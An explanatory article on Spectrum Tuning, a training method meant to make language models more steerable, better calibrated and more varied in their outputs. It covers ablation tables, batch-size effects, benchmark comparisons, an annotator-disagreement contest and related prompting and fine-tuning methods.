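Spectrum Tuning trains on every output in the document, so the model learns to predict outputs after seeing no examples, one example, two examples and so on. A document with 17 outputs provides 17 predictions to learn from instead of one. *MetaICL* also uses different data. Its language tasks have a single right answer, so its examples mostly serve capability elicitation rather than in-context steerability.

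Sorensen and colleagues also credit a 2024 project that reduced repetitive outputs by training models on samples from evenly spread distributions. Spectrum Tuning adds examples to the prompt and uses far more data. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, likewise restricts the loss to selected tokens.

### Which parts of the method matter?

The researchers changed one part of the method at a time and averaged the results over their three models. In the table below, multiple-choice loss is relative to the default method, and divergence is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from a target distribution. Yield is the number of distinct valid outputs in 100 samples. The prompt contains a description, three examples or both.

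| Version | Multiple-choice loss | Divergence | Yield, description | Yield, examples | Yield, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Spectrum Tuning, default | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Loss on first output only | 1.03 | 0.067 | 37.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Loss on last output only | 1.02 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
| Loss on all tokens | 1.01 | 0.075 | 33.0 | 40.6 | 47.1 |
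| 3,900 sequences of capability data | 1.03 | 0.111 | 12.7 | 21.2 | 39.5 |
| 3,900 sequences of Spectrum Suite | 1.03 | 0.086 | 21.8 | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Markers copied from brackets | 1.43 | 0.063 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Markers set at random | 1.44 | 0.079 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 26.4 |
| Start from instruction-tuned weights | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

Which outputs the model is trained on affects the results much as the theory predicts. A model trained only on first outputs does well when given a description, but its yield with three examples falls from 42.1 to 33.0. Training only on last outputs, as in *MetaICL*, does not teach the model to answer without examples. It cuts the yield from a description by more than half and makes the divergence worse than the base model's. Computing the loss on all tokens, including descriptions and inputs, gives slightly worse results than the default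 on nearly every measure.

Training on capability data, which come from benchmarks with right answers, led to a higher divergence and a lower yield from a description than training on the same amount of Spectrum Suite data. Multiple-choice loss was the same for both, so at this small scale the type of data mattered more for coverage and distributional alignment than for steerability. Sorensen and colleagues leave open which parts of Spectrum Suite matter most.

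### The markers borrowed from instruction-tuned models

The parts of a document are labeled with markers, which are special tokens the base model has not learned to use. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The default method starts from the base model's weights but copies the embeddings of two or three markers from the developer's instruction-tuned version.

Most results got worse without these borrowed embeddings. Copying the embeddings of bracket characters instead raised multiple-choice loss by 43 percent, to above the untrained base model's, and lowered yield in all three settings. But accuracy rose by 3 percent and the divergence improved to 0.063, so the model still estimated the answers' relative likelihoods well.

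One possible explanation is that the model hadn't learned to use the end marker properly. Failing to predict the marker would increase the loss on every short answer without changing which answer ranks first. It would also spoil generated outputs by letting them run past the end of the answer. Random embeddings did broader damage, reducing accuracy by 13 percent.

Spectrum Tuning as published therefore depends partly on the post-training it is meant to improve on, and the researchers list reducing this dependence as future work. The ablations also omit a useful control, a base model with the borrowed embeddings and the new format but no further training. This control would show how much of the increase in yield from a description (5.8 to 36.7) comes from the format alone.

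Starting from the full instruction-tuned model works almost as well as the default. Spectrum Tuning reduced the instruction-tuned models' relative loss from 2.62 to 1.08 and their divergence from 0.228 to 0.069. Like the quick recovery that Dierking and colleagues saw after recognition training, this drop suggests that post-training suppresses much of a model's ability to vary its answers without erasing it.

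### Training set-up and batch size

The researchers trained all three models on four 80-gigabyte A100 graphics processors. Training took about 26 hours for Gemma, 30 for Qwen and 16 for Llama. They lightly tuned the settings on Gemma, using training tasks they had set aside, and used the same settings for the other two models. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, started at 0.000003 and declined steadily.

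The model processed sequences in batches of 2,048 and updated its weights after each batch, so one pass through 38,800 sequences gave only about 19 updates. After the main experiments, Sorensen and colleagues suspected that the models were underfit, meaning that they had not learned all they could from the data. They tried smaller batches, which give more updates from the same data.

| Batch size | Approximate updates | Multiple-choice loss | Multiple-choice accuracy | Divergence | Yield, description |
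|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| 1,024 | 38 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.065 | 43.5 |
| 512 | 76 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.063 | 44.8 |
| 256 | 152 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 0.063 | 45.9 |

Loss and accuracy are relative to the original setting. The first halving of the batch size produced most of the gain in yield. Accuracy also improved with smaller batches, but multiple-choice loss got worse, which suggests that the models became overconfident on some questions.

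At a batch size of 512, nearly all of the added loss comes from one task, predicting how strongly a UK resident agrees with a statement. Gemma's loss on it rose from 2.47 to 3.53, and Llama's from 1.99 to 2.58. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's and Llama's losses stayed the same, and Qwen's fell from 1.48 to 1.38.

The researchers consider a batch size of 512 a good compromise. They based this on results from the test tasks, so the reported gains may be slightly overstated. Their main results still use the original batch size of 2,048.

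## How well do Spectrum-Tuned models perform, and where do they fall short?

Sorensen and colleagues compared each Spectrum-Tuned model with the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. Spectrum Tuning usually beats instruction tuning by a wide margin on all three aims. The base model is harder to beat because it already varies its answers without further training.

### Steerability on new tasks

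The steerability test repeats the earlier comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, but only on tasks from the sources the researchers kept out of training.

| Spectrum-Tuned compared with base | Comparisons | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice loss | 15 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Free-text loss | 33 | 4 | 28 | 1 |

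The World Values Survey task is a typical case:

| Model | Loss, base | Loss, Spectrum-Tuned | Loss, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, Spectrum-Tuned | Accuracy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.50 | 1.36 | 4.10 | 42.1% | 42.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen | 1.74 | 1.48 | 4.35 | 41.1% | 44.3% | 40.6% |
| Llama | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 41.6% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Gemma's loss fell from 1.50 to 1.36, which means that the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer rose from about 22 to 26 percent. Its top guess was right about as often as before, so Spectrum Tuning mostly improved the model's estimates of how likely each answer was, more than its ability to pick the likeliest one. Some of the gain may come from learning the format, since a base model's loss rises when it puts any probability on text other than an answer.

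Accuracy changed more on two other tasks. In the number game, it rose from 64.3 to 70.2 percent for Gemma and from 62.5 to 69.1 percent for Llama. On a task about simulated travelers' flight preferences, Llama's accuracy fell from 42.0 to 33.4 percent even though its loss improved. With a batch size of 512, it fell only to 40.9 percent.

The many ties on free text are harder to interpret because this test could easily miss a small gain in steerability. Most of the loss on a long written opinion comes from wording that no model could predict from two earlier opinions.

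### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent should be correct. To measure this, the researchers sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the share of correct predictions and the average confidence in bin b. A model that was 90 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time would have an error of 0.20.

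On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's error was 0.015 for the base model, 0.223 after instruction tuning and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning. Across the five multiple-choice tasks and three models, the Spectrum-Tuned model had the lowest error in 9 of 15 cases. The base model was best in four and Llama's instruction-tuned version in two. Three of the base model's four wins were by 0.003 or less. The fourth was on predicting how strongly a UK resident agrees with a statement, where Spectrum Tuning raised Gemma's error from 0.069 to 0.116.

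A model that ignored the examples and always gave the population's average answers could be well calibrated, so good calibration alone does not show that a model has learned anything about a person. The lower loss on the same tasks makes the calibration result meaningful.

### Covering the valid answers

To test coverage, the researchers wrote 22 tasks whose answers software can check, such as naming a US state, a chemical element or a prime number. They drew 100 answers per task from each model at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Validity is the share of answers that are correct, diversity is the share of valid answers that are distinct, and yield is the number of distinct valid answers. If 60 of 100 answers are valid and 30 of those are distinct, validity is 60 percent, diversity is 50 percent and yield is 30.

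Spectrum Tuning helped most when the prompt contained only a description. In that setting, the Spectrum-Tuned version of Gemma had a yield of 40.5, compared with 6.2 for the better of its other two versions. The yields were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama.

Spectrum-Tuned models reached over 60 percent validity with about 50 percent diversity. More than 70 percent of the instruction-tuned models' answers were valid, but only about 5 percent of the valid answers from Gemma and Qwen were distinct, and about 30 percent of those from Llama. Base models gave varied answers, but fewer than 20 percent were valid.

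Examples close much of this gap. Averaged over the three models, a base model with three examples and no description had a yield of 37.2, slightly above the 36.7 of a Spectrum-Tuned model with only a description. Spectrum Tuning therefore adds less than the headline figures indicate for someone who has a base model and a few good examples. The instruction-tuned models gained less from examples, reaching 21.5.

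The scoring compares exact strings, so "KY" and "Kentucky" count as two answers in a task that accepts either form. Some tasks have very few possible answers, such as the days of the week, so the average yield cannot come close to 100.

Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities, which adds variety but also errors. To see whether this could fix an instruction-tuned model, the researchers repeated the test at eight temperatures from 0.5 to 10. With each model at its best temperature, the Spectrum-Tuned model still had the highest yield in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt type. The exception was Qwen with three examples and no description.

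### What human judges found

The researchers recruited 245 people in the US to judge Gemma's answers to open-ended chat prompts, because software can't check whether a joke or a story is a valid reply. Each version of the model gave four answers to each of 200 prompts, 100 from NoveltyBench-Curated and 100 from Infinite-Chats-Eval. An answer counted as valid if at least three of four judges accepted it, and a separate model decided which answers were duplicates.

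On NoveltyBench-Curated, Spectrum-Tuned models produced significantly more distinct valid answers than the base or instruction-tuned models. On Infinite-Chats-Eval, they did not differ significantly from the base models. The instruction-tuned models produced the fewest on both. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many Infinite-Chats prompts set specific requirements, such as a reply of five words, which the Spectrum-Tuned models often failed to meet. They suggest that the method may work best for short outputs.

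The judges agreed on validity about three-quarters of the time, which is moderate agreement after accounting for chance. They also chose among three options to compare the models' overall diversity and quality. They agreed on only 39 percent of the diversity judgments and 42 percent of the quality judgments, so these comparisons are weak evidence.

The researchers also tried prompts with four sample exchanges, because neither the base model nor the Spectrum-Tuned model had learned to chat. A larger instruction-tuned Gemma wrote the replies in those exchanges, so this version of the test still relied on ordinary post-training.

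### Matching a distribution

In the distributional alignment tests, each prompt describes a setting and asks a question, with no examples. The researchers rescaled the model's probabilities for the valid answers to add up to 1, then computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution. Across seven held-out datasets, including personality ratings, film and book data, and opinion surveys, they made 21 comparisons with the base models. Spectrum Tuning improved the match in 10, made no significant difference in 10 and worsened it in 1. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had improved on base models with unseen datasets.

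| Divergence from target | Base | Spectrum-Tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, Gemma | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.185 |
| Urn, Qwen | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.198 |
| Urn, Llama | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.086 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma | 0.094 | 0.077 | 0.270 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.274 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.163 |

Spectrum Tuning cut divergence by 70 percent or more for Gemma and Llama on the urn task, which involves random draws with known probabilities. On GlobalOpinionQA, which requires knowledge of how people in a given country answer, the cuts were 18 and 16 percent, and Qwen did not improve. This fits the method's design, since training can teach a model to express a distribution it can work out, but about 19 updates are unlikely to teach it much about public opinion in dozens of countries. With a batch size of 512, Qwen beat its base model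 on GlobalOpinionQA by 0.075 to 0.088.

The rescaling step favors the base models, which put only about half of their probability on valid answers. A user who sampled from them would have to discard about half the results. Spectrum-Tuned models put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, almost as much as instruction-tuned models.

### Chat, size and safety

Spectrum Tuning doesn't turn a base model into a good assistant. These are Gemma's scores on general benchmarks:

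| Benchmark | Base | Spectrum-Tuned | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 6.9 | 5.9 | 53.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 43.6 | 40.7 | 80.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 72.7 | 73.8 | 82.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 44.8 | 45.8 | 59.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 25.0 | 25.7 | 37.7 |

The Spectrum-Tuned model stays close to the base model throughout. The other two models show a similar pattern, though some of their scores changed more. Qwen's GPQA score fell from 38.6 to 33.9, and Llama's IFEval score rose from 29.6 to 37.7.

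The researchers think chat quality and their three aims may fundamentally conflict, because a chat model has to give the one reply that people like best rather than many different ones. If so, they suggest that developers train separate models and either choose one for each use or combine them when generating text. In one existing approach, a base model drafts varied examples and an instruction-tuned model refines them. The researchers leave open the possibility that a single model could do both, but their experiments don't show whether it could, because they never trained a model for both at once.

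The experiments also cover only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues see no reason the findings would not extend to larger models, but they have not tested this.

Spectrum-Tuned models also lack safety guardrails. They try to follow any description and examples, whatever the content. The researchers argue that releasing their models adds little risk because the base models were already public and had the same capabilities. That argument would not apply to a developer who keeps a powerful base model private because of what it can do. That developer would have to modify the method, for instance by training the model to refuse outputs that break a policy. Refusals would deliberately limit steerability, and the researchers leave open how to add them without also weakening steerability for allowed outputs.

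### A contest in predicting disagreement

Sorensen also used Spectrum Tuning in OptICL, a system that predicts how individual annotators will label a text. He entered it in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements contest, which had four datasets covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Entrants had to predict each annotator's label and the spread of labels across annotators.

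OptICL, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), starts from Gemma 3 12B, applies an early version of Spectrum Tuning with a slightly smaller mix of data, and then trains further on the contest dataset. To predict an annotator's rating, it includes as many of their past ratings as fit in a 3,000-token prompt. It averages the predictions for individuals to estimate the overall spread of ratings.

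OptICL won both parts of the contest, with an average rank of 1.5 in each. Sorensen then removed one component at a time. The table shows errors in predicting individual labels, where lower is better:

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No Spectrum Tuning | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| No training on the contest dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
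| Neither kind of training | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Only one past rating in the prompt | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Best other team | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

Spectrum Tuning made a significant difference only on irony, and Sorensen doesn't know why. The early version wasn't trained on irony data, so the gain must have carried over from other tasks. The paraphrase and entailment test sets had only 50 items each, too few to detect a small effect. The sarcasm set had 704 items, so the lack of an effect there is more informative.

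Most of OptICL's success therefore came from the annotators' past ratings and from training on the contest data. Model size also mattered. An untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma had about the same error on irony as the 12-billion-parameter model with Spectrum Tuning alone (0.312 against 0.316), and a lower error on sarcasm (0.176 against 0.191).

The overall runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), prompted a language model with selected examples of an annotator's past labels to predict the next one, then combined the predictions. Its error on irony was 0.300, only 0.011 higher than OptICL's.

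### Would prompting be enough?

The coverage tests sampled one answer per call, but a user can also ask for many answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), released the same month as Spectrum Tuning, introduced a method that prompts a model for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text, so a post-trained model tends to give the most typical joke. When the prompt asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the most typical reply is a varied set.

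In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking directly and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. The method also works on closed models such as GPT-4.1, whereas Spectrum Tuning requires access to a model's weights and, in its default form, a base model.

A plainer prompt that asks a model to list as many valid answers as possible can also work well. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this gave more varied answers than asking for one or two at a time. With this prompt and a limit of 50 answers, Llama 3.1 8B gave 96.9 percent of the valid answers to questions with a fixed list, such as countries in North America. This seriously challenges the coverage results, because many of the 22 tasks also have a fixed list of answers. Open-ended questions were harder. On prompts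 from real chats, the best of 18 models got 23.8 percent of the maximum score, which depends on both the quality and number of answers.

Prompting can also help models produce accurate distributions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. It chose the first in all 200 calls, but described the split correctly when asked for the whole distribution in one reply. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. Over five such tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and at least 0.43 for every method of sampling one answer at a time. Adding examples to the prompt barely helped.

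The gap was smaller on 100 US survey questions. GPT-4o's error was 0.46 when asked to play 100 people with different demographics and 0.22 when asked to estimate the overall distribution. Someone who only needs a survey's likely percentages can therefore get a better estimate from one prompt than from simulating many respondents, though an error of 0.22 is still large.

Neither trick solves the problem of predicting the woman's eleventh film rating. Listing answers doesn't reveal which one she would give, and Jang and colleagues asked for the answers of a whole population, not of one person with a known history. The contest is closer to her case, and the trained system beat prompting there by a small margin on irony and a larger one on sarcasm. But the two teams differed in more than their training, so we can't tell from the contest how much Spectrum Tuning adds over a good prompt.

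### Other ways to train for variety

Simpler training can also restore variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three surveys. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the city debating car-free streets, this chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 for residents and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer. Dividing the model's chance by the residents' gives a ratio of 2.6. Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, all four came close to 1.

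A model with a ratio of 1 has the right amount of variety but may still give individual answers the wrong shares. For example, a model that swapped the 50 and 20 percent shares would also score 1. The models were also trained on data from the populations they were meant to match, whereas Spectrum Tuning aims to handle new populations from a description or a few examples.

The method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) prompts a model for a series of different solutions to a problem, then fine-tunes the model on them so that it varies its answers without the special prompt. On three coding benchmarks, this raised the chance that at least one of 100 or more attempts would succeed. The method did not help models whose answers were already fairly diverse. The paper compares it with only one outside method, another form of fine-tuning called P-SFT, so we don't know whether it works better than Spectrum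 Tuning.
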